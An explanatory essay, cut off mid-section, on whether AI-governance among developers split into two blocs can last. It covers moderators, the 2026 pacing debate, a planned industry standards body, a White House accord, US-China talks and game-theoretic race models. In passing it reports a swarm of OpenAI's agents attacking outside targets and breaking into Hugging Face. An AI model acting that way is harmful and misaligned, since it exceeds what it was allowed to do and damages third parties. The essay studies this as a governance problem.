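# The stability of governance among AI developers split into two opposed blocs

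## What two blocs, a moderator and stability mean

Governance among AI developers is the rules, promises and shared bodies through which the companies that build the most capable AI systems limit what they build and how fast. It is harder to tell whether such governance can last when the developers split into two opposed camps and no outsider can moderate between them. Political scientists have argued about the same arrangement among states since the Cold War. Much of the vocabulary comes from them, including "stable", which they use in more than one sense.

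Companies build nearly all of these systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry. OpenAI produced the most (19), followed by Google (12), the Chinese firm Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5). By country, the United States produced 50 and China 30. "Notable" covers more than "frontier", which means the most capable general systems of the moment, but the count gives a fair idea of who the developers are. Their models are close in capability. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Such rivals might want common rules because they share a risk. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, in *We Must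 Pace the Frontier* (2026). The companies also fear that if they slow down alone, they will fall behind those that don't. Amodei therefore argued for coordinated pacing, which means holding capability to a speed that safety work can match. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The companies don't want competition itself to end either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits it with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

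### Blocs and their members

A bloc is a group of developers or of states that acts together against another such group on a contested question. Two divisions matter for AI, one among American companies and the other between American and Chinese developers. Two firms can be opponents in one division and allies in the other.

Two blocs differ from two large firms because each bloc must also keep its own members to what it has agreed. The chief executive of a single firm can order a slowdown and expect it to happen, but when a bloc of three companies promises to slow down, any of the three chief executives can leave, cheat or interpret the promise loosely. If one company quietly starts a larger training run, the other two have to get it to stop, expel it or follow it, and the opposing bloc has to guess whether one company has cheated or the whole bloc has abandoned the deal.

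How well a bloc holds together may depend on how much its leader needs the other members. The political scientist Frank Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, argues that a great power able to defend itself can leave a reckless ally isolated until the ally backs down. He cites the United States, which restrained Britain and France after they seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Germany in 1914, by contrast, felt it could not do without Austria-Hungary, its only European ally, and Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia pulled it into a general war. If the same logic applies to companies, a bloc with one dominant developer should be easier to hold together than a bloc of equals. It might not apply, since companies can buy each other.

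### Three senses of "stable"

Many scholars of international relations call a system stable if it has few wars, and the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* uses the word this way. Karl Deutsch and David Singer, two political scientists whom Wayman discusses, meant a system likely to stay in a steady, peaceful state. A system can have one of these properties without the other, and if it has a shared rule-making body, that body can also fail.

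Durable division means the membership of the two blocs doesn't change. Durable restraint means that neither bloc races ahead or attacks the other, because neither would gain by it. Game theorists would call this an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Capacity to decide means a shared body can still adopt and revise rules when the blocs disagree.

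In an invented example, six companies share a standards body. Alder, Birch and Cedar form one bloc, and Flint, Granite and Slate form the other. Each company has one vote, and a rule needs four votes to pass. Alder's bloc proposes that outside testers examine every new model for sixty days before release, and Flint's bloc opposes it.

Suppose all six vote with their blocs every quarter. Each vote is tied 3–3, no rule exists, and everyone releases untested models as fast as possible. The division is durable, but there is no restraint and the body can't decide anything.

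Suppose the companies had all begun testing out of habit, before the body existed. Each expects its rivals to stop testing the same day it does, and thinks it would lose more in the resulting race than it would gain from a head start. So all six keep testing. Meanwhile, Cedar falls out with its partners and joins the stones, Flint joins the other bloc, and the body stays split 3–3 on whether to update the tests for a new kind of model. Restraint lasts in this case even though the blocs' membership has changed and the body is deadlocked.

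In another case, the camps start as they originally were, but Slate votes with the other camp in exchange for a slower phase-in, and the rule passes 4–2. A quarter later Slate returns to its original camp, Birch joins it, and the body cuts the sixty days to thirty. The body can plainly make decisions, but the camps change at every vote. Because nobody checks compliance, the outvoted companies keep releasing untested models, and the others soon do the same.

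The unbroken 3–3 split is the easiest of these to mistake for order, since nothing visible ever changes.

### What a moderator does

A moderator is an actor outside both blocs that can change the outcome between them. There are four ways to do it.

- A balancer joins the weaker side. In the usual telling, sixteenth-century England kept itself free to lean against whichever of France and Spain threatened to dominate. The job takes weight: Queen Mary University of London's *The return of major power war* describes powers so placed that, in wartime, their change of alliance can turn a victory into a defeat.
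- A mediator carries proposals and information. Henry Kissinger did this when he shuttled between governments in the Middle East, and Wayman explains why it can work: a neutral can put forward terms that a government would reject if they came from its enemy. A more modest version is to offer a place to meet, as France offered Paris to the United States and North Vietnam in 1968.
- A tie-breaker casts the deciding vote. The vice-president of the United States does so when the Senate divides equally. Arbitration is a close relative, in which the two sides give a neutral party the power to settle the dispute. Governments rarely agree to it, for exactly that reason.
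- An enforcer punishes breach. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, can fine a brokerage or expel it from the trade.

*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the name under discussion. Such a body would be part of one bloc, not a moderator, if that bloc's members set it up, fund it and can close it down. FINRA's penalties are effective partly because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, backs them.

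An actor that does one of these jobs well may be useless at another, because the jobs have different and sometimes incompatible requirements. A mediator needs tolerable relations with both blocs, which a balancer damages as soon as it picks a side. A small neutral country can host talks but lacks the power to act as a balancer. A tie-breaker needs a seat and a rule that both blocs accepted beforehand, and an enforcer needs evidence of a breach and the means to penalize it.

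The proposals for AI are uneven in the same way. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants inside each frontier company would have employee-like access and would report on whether the company was keeping its commitments. They could therefore do a large part of a mediator's work, carrying credible information between rivals who don't believe each other, but they would have no vote and no power to fine anyone. The US government could be an enforcer among American companies if Congress gave it the authority to block training runs and releases. Amodei suggested this in November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The government could not do the same to a developer in China, which would also regard it as a party to the dispute. So a claim that two blocs have no moderator needs to specify which of a moderator's jobs nobody can do.

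Some moderation can also happen without an outsider. Wayman describes cross-cutting cleavages, where a government's opponent on one issue is its ally on another, so both have something to lose from a complete break. Two AI developers that disagree about pacing, for example, might still want the same liability law. But Wayman warns that a party under threat on one issue has a reason to inflame another to try to split the coalition against it.

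### The default outcome

The default outcome is what happens while a body adopts nothing. It determines the effect of deadlock, which is the failure to adopt any proposal because each bloc can block the other's. Under the six companies' charter, models are released immediately when there is no rule, so deadlock lets every release go ahead at once. If the charter instead required four votes for each release, the same 3–3 split would halt every release, even if no company had changed its opinion.

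This is why it matters who benefits from the default. The bloc that prefers the default only has to prevent changes. Its opponents have to win somebody over, usually by making concessions, and they have to concede more if delay hurts them more. Political scientists call any actor whose agreement is needed to change the default a veto player.

In late 2026, the default for American AI companies was to keep building. Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House, while the models kept growing more powerful. The default therefore changes over time, and a camp that waits a year to bargain will be bargaining over different systems.

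It is unclear who gains from the status quo. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was winning. If so, a leading advocate of changing the status quo was also gaining the most from it. This could be a sign of sincerity, but David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, drew the opposite conclusion. In remarks carried by Ya Libnan, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't. Karpf and Sacks could both be right, since a leader may profit from a race and then from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Knowing what each company privately expects if nothing passes would help predict how a deadlock will go, but public statements are a weak guide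 to those expectations.

### Polarity and polarisation

Polarity is the number of major powers in a system. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* describes this definition as one of the few widely accepted premises about the term. Polarisation is how tightly a system's members have grouped into hostile camps, regardless of how many major powers there are.

Half a dozen strong AI companies could form two blocs, as the great powers in Europe did in the Second World War. The best-known argument that a two-sided world is stable, by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, concerns polarity, meaning the number of great powers. It assumes two superpowers, each strong enough to deter the other and to control the extremists on its own side. It therefore gives little reason to expect stability from two coalitions of middling firms, none of which can control its partners.

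### What the evidence can bear

Nobody has observed two blocs of AI developers for long enough to know how such a system ends. The developers' own conduct is the most direct evidence, but it covers a short period, and much of it consists of statements by interested parties. Actions that involve a sacrifice deserve more weight than essays. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei confirmed one such action, a six-week delay in pre-training Anthropic's next model, but a single delay can't show whether restraint would last if a rival refused to match it.

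Formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as how large the penalty for racing must be before developers do better by holding back, but not whether those assumptions fit OpenAI or Alibaba. Models with only two players also leave out the problem of keeping a bloc's members from leaving, because they treat each bloc as a single decision-maker.

Statistical studies cover many real conflicts and can find patterns that no single history would reveal. But these patterns are correlations among states, and they may not hold even from one century to the next. Wayman compared alliance patterns with wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965. In the twentieth century, tight clustering of alliances into two camps was associated with more war, as he had predicted, but the nineteenth-century data seemed to contradict him. This inconsistency is a reason to be cautious about applying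 such correlations to AI developers.

Experiments are better for establishing cause and effect, since a researcher can add or remove a third party and keep everything else the same. But the players are usually strangers who have little at stake and will never meet again. Crisis exercises involve people with relevant experience and can reveal moves that no one had thought of, though a handful of runs provides very little evidence of how often anything would happen.

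Case histories cover high stakes and long periods. Rival camps of technology firms are the closest match in kind because they involve real companies, defections and money, although the loser of a fight over a technical standard can generally adopt the winner's product and stay in business. Alliances between states involve dangers closer to those that worry AI developers, but states don't go bankrupt, merge, or lose half their scientists to a competitor. Bodies built for two hostile camps show how particular voting rules and tie-breaks work in practice, which no model can show. Most of these bodies had the backing of a treaty, a statute or an outside power from the start, so their survival doesn't show that the rules would have held without that backing.

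## How AI developers were aligned in 2026

Nearly all the evidence from the developers' own conduct dates from the second half of 2026, when American companies argued in public over whether to slow down together. That argument alone does not amount to a split into two blocs, and only one side has clearly acted as a bloc.

### The September endorsements

The idea of slowing down together was circulating by July, when the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. That month Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for an American organization to test the most powerful systems before release. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that his essay prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a common standards body. Those talks began before Amodei published his own essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI,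 Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety requirements and agreed ways to decide when development should slow or stop. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) sets out these positions company by company.

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12, and within nine hours the heads of three other laboratories had joined him in endorsing a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of their replies. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work.

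It isn't clear that the developers endorsed the same thing. Altman said that progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be. Anthropic and OpenAI both made a more concrete commitment than a social media post by agreeing to admit embedded evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could count as a sacrifice, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have acted that day to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't set, since midterm elections were 51 days off and legislators were demanding action.

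### The objections

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, faces significant liability if they cause harm, and can act on its own. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, held that a company should pace itself until it is confident that the market would appreciate what it releases, and that no new laws were needed.

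The liability argument is strongest when one company's product harms people who can identify the company and sue it. It is weaker when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, and courts rule only after the damage is done. It also doesn't account for the fear of falling behind, which affects responsible companies as much as careless ones. Amodei and Zuckerberg therefore disagree largely about whether the main danger is a careless company, which can correct itself, or the race among companies, which no single company can stop.

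David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had called the plan regulatory capture, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, also quote Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, who said developers were free to slow down but their competitors wouldn't. Cornyn was arguing for leaving the companies alone, but Amodei gives the same reason for wanting coordination. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down, but would do so only if others did, would still fail Sacks's test. The economists Fudenberg and Koh formally modeled this choice in response to the September events.

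Other critics accepted the aim but objected to who was in charge of it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the leading laboratories a "cartel". He objected specifically to Amodei's request that regulators let the laboratories coordinate on safety standards, since competition law normally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the start-up that OpenAI's agents had broken into, wrote that a handful of laboratories could not solve AI safety behind closed doors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed both "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but insisted that a broad range of companies, countries and fields be represented.

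### What each side stands to gain

The stated positions on both sides fit their commercial interests fairly well. 정 (2026) points out in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, that Nvidia sells more chips when companies build more models and data centers. Meta, one of Nvidia's main customers, is also expanding an open ecosystem that other developers can build on, and it worries that rules imposed in advance would favor large, well-funded developers with closed models.

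Anthropic and OpenAI would find rules easier to operate under if they had helped to write them. 정 cites Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about twice what it had spent a year earlier, and that Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times what it had spent. The newspaper interpreted this as an effort by both companies to prevent excessive regulation and influence whatever rules did emerge. The figures cover only one camp, so they don't show which camp spends more on politics. Jensen Huang made the cruder accusation that the laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

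This does not settle which side is right, because each side's arguments would be convenient for it whether true or false. Google is harder to place because it sells cloud computing and so profits from a fast build-out, much as Nvidia does, yet it is helping to plan the standards body.

### A standards body without its opponents

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight of that body. The plan depended on a White House executive order, but Stan reports that a draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Gold reports that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea, but it isn't known whether his advice caused the draft to fail.

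The White House had also told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government would get involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. That condition gives a company of Meta's size close to a veto, since the government stays out for as long as Meta disagrees.

However, the veto covers only the government's part. By late September the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. That decision left the authority without the public backing that gives FINRA's penalties much of their force.

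The authority would have four main tasks on the plan that Asianet Newsable describes:

- support for outside organizations that test models before release
- guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- definitions of what the laboratories' voluntary commitments mean in practice
- qualifications for independent auditors

The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought that the government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lacked the resources to test them thoroughly. Nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The division of seats on its board was also undecided, whereas FINRA, which regulates brokers, specifies the division of its board seats in its rules. Little has been made public about the group's progress since September.

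The third task could matter even without penalties. Amodei and Altman have both promised pacing, and a shared definition of pacing would let each notice when the other stopped doing it. But this would work only for members of the authority. If Meta stays out, the authority can't learn much about Meta's training runs, and members will have to guess what Meta is doing when they decide how far to hold back.

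### The accord that both camps signed

Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed the slowdown in mid-September. On September 29, their companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company. The accord looks at first like a compromise between the opposing camps.

The accord's milestones suggest that neither side had to give up much. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met with all six signatories and set dates (listed in CNA, 2026).

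| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

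The accord's milestones cover only each company's control of itself. No company checks another, and none promises to build more slowly. This is close to what Zuckerberg had asked for all along. Amodei could also sign because the accord gives him some of the monitoring he wants and doesn't prevent him from seeking more. The two camps therefore agree on a minimum but still disagree about coordinated pacing.

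The accord still has some value in promoting restraint, because an external auditor inside Meta might produce findings that its rivals would believe, if they saw them. But each company hires and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. None of the deadlines had passed when the group met in December, so compliance could not yet be judged.

### Are there two blocs?

The next table compares seven companies' positions on five issues, according to Huamani, 정, CNA and The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published so that anyone can run it. A dash means these articles don't describe a clear position for that company on that issue.

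| Company | Coordinated slower pace | Common standards body | Outside evaluators | White House accord | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | Planning it | Committed to embedded evaluators | Signed | Leading models closed |
| OpenAI | For | Planning it | Committed to embedded evaluators | Signed | Leading models closed |
| Google | Hassabis for; Pichai wants guardrails without a slowdown | Planning it | For | Signed | Leading models closed |
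| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | For | Wary | Wants competitors to review models | Signed | — |
| Meta | Against | Reportedly against | Not opposed | Signed | Favors broad access; may withhold its strongest models |
| Nvidia (under Jensen Huang) | Against | Against new rules | — | Signed | — |
| Microsoft | For "deliberate pacing" | Wants broad representation | For | Not a signatory | Favors an open ecosystem |

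Musk is the clearest example of a developer who sides with different rivals on different issues. He agrees with Amodei about pace, but shares Zuckerberg's wariness of letting a few large companies lead rule-making through a joint body. He is also suing OpenAI, whose chief executive endorsed the same essay on the same day. Musk would prefer competitors to have a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep one another honest. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults, so his proposal would need someone to judge disputed findings.

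Meta doesn't object to independent evaluation itself, which puts it closer to Anthropic on that issue than its position on pace would suggest. These are cross-cutting cleavages like those Wayman described among governments.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google form a bloc because they act together, through a working group with a planned launch date. Meta and Nvidia hold similar views and have a close commercial relationship, but 정 reports that their chief executives put their positions to Trump separately. The camp against coordination also includes investors and officials, but Meta is its only leading American developer, since Nvidia mainly supplies chips. Cohere does not add another developer to this camp, since Gomez wants guardrails but objects to who would write them.

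The New York Times wrote of "increasingly entrenched rival factions", but its own grouping of executives doesn't divide them so clearly. It puts Amodei alone under "slow down", Altman and Musk under "shifted", and Hassabis, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang in the middle. Wang once co-wrote a strategy paper that described superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb, so Meta's leaders, like Google's, hold differing views.

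AI developers also show little sign of lasting division. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favored regulation. He had softened that position by mid-2025, but by September 2026 he was again calling for a slower pace. Nvidia's stance was largely Jensen Huang's own, and he resigned in November. Camps that depend on a few people's views could change if one of those people changes their mind or leaves.

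The loose disagreement among companies could still harden into two organized blocs without anyone changing their mind about AI. Companies can hold a range of opinions about the standards body until it opens, but then each must join or stay out. If members start requiring their customers or suppliers to follow its rules, staying out will become costly.

### American and Chinese developers

The second division, between the United States and China, looks more like two blocs, but the actors are governments rather than developers. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

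On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would warn each other directly of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said there should be no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

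Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. Whether the dialogue itself held a working session by the end of the month is unclear. Accounts of what the presidents agreed also differ in strength:

- Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
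- Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, has Xi calling for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no new AI commitment.
- The boldest version, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and without confirmation from either government its claim deserves little weight.

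At the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

The think tank Chatham House explains why the United States and China might talk but still fail to reach a binding agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China can't accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Enforceable agreements are therefore politically untenable for both governments at present, and serious cooperation may have to wait for a crisis in which inaction is clearly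 worse than coordination.

Chatham House describes global discussions as at a standstill, which is too strong if the alert channel works. But its argument is compatible with such a channel, because either government can warn the other about a runaway model without opening its own laboratories to inspection, and either can stop answering without legal consequences. The channel might prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but it gives neither country a reason to build more slowly.

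The rivalry also limits what American companies can agree on among themselves. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Nobody knows how many months of pacing the narrow American lead would allow. Among opponents of pacing, Zuckerberg has warned that rules slowing American releases would hand the lead to China, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has made a similar case against hasty regulation. Chinese restraint would weaken this objection, but Berkowitz saw no comparable movement for a slowdown in China in September.

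### Who could moderate

The American government is the strongest candidate for mediator or enforcer among American companies. It can mediate, since it brought all six signatories into one room in December, but it lacks the statute it would need to enforce. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump named four officials to lead in October, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The director of CAISI, which would supply the technical evidence, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). When the companies needed a tiebreaker on the standards body, the White House declined to be one and asked for industry consensus before it would help.

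The government is not neutral either. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported, and Sacks advises him. But 정 describes a split in the White House between officials who want more oversight for national security and others who worry about the effect on innovation. Congress might act instead. In September, John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was helping to draft a bipartisan bill with guardrails for the riskiest models.

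Outside evaluators could act only as mediators, and their independence is disputed. Amodei's essay mentions two nonprofit groups, METR and Redwood Research, and critics asked whether Anthropic has too many ties to them. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said the regulators couldn't be anyone the companies know, a condition that is hard to meet in a small field. The people reportedly being considered as scientific advisers to the new authority include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Their knowledge is useful to all sides, but they gained much of it by working closely with one side. Evaluators are even less likely to work with both American and Chinese developers, because China objects to outside access.

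Other states have tried to mediate. On November 9 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and seven companies for a call on AI security. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French communiqué contained no timetable and no system of sanctions. France is more neutral than Washington but not entirely neutral, since Mistral is French.

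The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that in September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. The White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, rejected handing such matters to international institutions. The governments seeking oversight also have little power of their own. Chatham House says that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, and that many other countries put access to the technology ahead of strict governance. It compares the €1 billion that the EU allocated to enforce its AI Act with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. European regulators can enforce rules in their own market, but no group of these states could act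 as a balancer, which must be able to change the outcome by joining the weaker side.

Suppliers have the leverage that most of these states lack. Nvidia designs the chips behind most of the industry, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers. Any of them could in principle enforce commitments by refusing to serve a developer that broke them. But Nvidia loses sales whenever a developer slows down, and Google would be punishing its own competitors. Microsoft is closest to the middle because it supports pacing and opposes control by a few companies, but it has a partnership with OpenAI and builds its own AI tools. Large customers have less at stake in who wins and could refuse to buy models that no independent auditor had examined, but they would first have to organize. For now, the clearest use of suppliers' leverage is the American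 chip restrictions, which one rival imposes on the other.

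## Models of two rivals choosing to race or hold back

Game theorists study restraint between two rivals by specifying what each wants and finding the outcomes in which neither would want to change its own choice. In the simplest models, each rival chooses once between racing and holding back, and the result depends on how each ranks the four possible combinations of choices.

### Four games

| Game | Each rival's ranking, from best to worst | Equilibrium |
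|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race alone, both hold back, both race, hold back alone | Both race |
| Stag Hunt | Both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | Race alone, both hold back, hold back alone, both race | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock game | Race alone, both race, both hold back, hold back alone | Both race |

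In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. An inspector who reports cheating doesn't solve this alone, because each side would cheat even if it knew for certain that the other was holding back. Either an enforcer must also punish the cheat, or the two sides must expect to deal with each other for so long that cheating now would lose them cooperation later.

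The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this model, each rival prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race. Credible information can be enough to prevent a race, so a mediator could succeed without the power to fine anyone.

In Chicken, a mutual race is the worst result for both rivals, and each wants the other to yield. A tie-breaker could decide who gives way. Without one, each may hold out, hoping the other will yield first, which turns the game into a war of attrition.

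In the Deadlock game, a moderator can do almost nothing, because both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. They have no bargain to enforce, and neither races out of fear that the other will. A monitor would only confirm that both are racing, and a mediator would carry proposals that neither side wants. Only a change in the payoffs can help, which could come from a law that penalizes racing or an accident that changes minds about the danger.

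Two developers building at full speed could be playing any of these games, since even in Chicken both may race for a while in the hope that the other yields. The two may also rank the outcomes differently. If one bloc ranks them as in the Stag Hunt and the other as in Deadlock, the second races regardless and the first, knowing this, races too. Better communication would only confirm the first bloc's fears. Zuckerberg's rejection of a coordinated slowdown fits Deadlock, and Amodei's essay fits either the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a company can gain by misstating what it wants, so neither statement proves which outcomes the company prefers.

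### Which game are the developers in?

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model of an AI race, in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. Later modelers have mostly argued about the payoffs.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the think tank RAND, models the race using four quantities. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the harm from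 misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the payoff order of the Stag Hunt.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Two countries that both hold back can expect 6 each, and accelerating alone raises the expected prize to 8 before subtracting the shared loss. If that loss is 1, racing alone yields 7, so each country is tempted to race. If it is 3, racing alone yields only 5, and a country that trusts its rival to hold back would rather do the same. The two cases differ only in the size of the danger, not in the countries' characters or technology.

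The same formula can produce a Deadlock game if the cost c is slightly negative, meaning that acceleration benefits everyone. Abraham and colleagues call a negative cost implausible. They may be right about the actual cost, but some developers plausibly believe it is negative or close to it. Anyone who expects faster AI to cure diseases sooner and thinks the added risk is small believes c is negative.

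The game of Chicken hardly appears in RAND's model because the model assumes that one accelerating country causes as much harm as two. Once a rival has accelerated, holding back doesn't make anyone safer, so yielding is never the better choice. It could become the better choice if two racers were much more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption about harm among those that future work might alter.

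They also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, with countries earning returns in each round. If each country picks one speed and keeps it, both will hold back in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if restraint earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone, which seems unlikely for companies that sell their newest models. Restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to race forever once the other cheats. When AGI looks distant, this threat is enough as long as joint restraint earns more in the meantime than a joint race. When AGI looks close, the threat is weaker because there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

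In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that many advocates of racing see a Prisoner's Dilemma but have misjudged the payoffs. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone, where only the order of the numbers matters. They first lower the joint race to 1 because of its catastrophic risks. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 1 is still better than 0, so making a race look terrible may not be enough to stop it.

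They next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because a rival that is only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, steal the leading model or attack the data center that runs it. Finally, they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. This last step is the most debatable for two hostile blocs, which may be unable to arrange the enforceable agreements and shared safety research that provide part of the extra value.

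*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be to affect the choice between racing and pausing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win has a value of 1.

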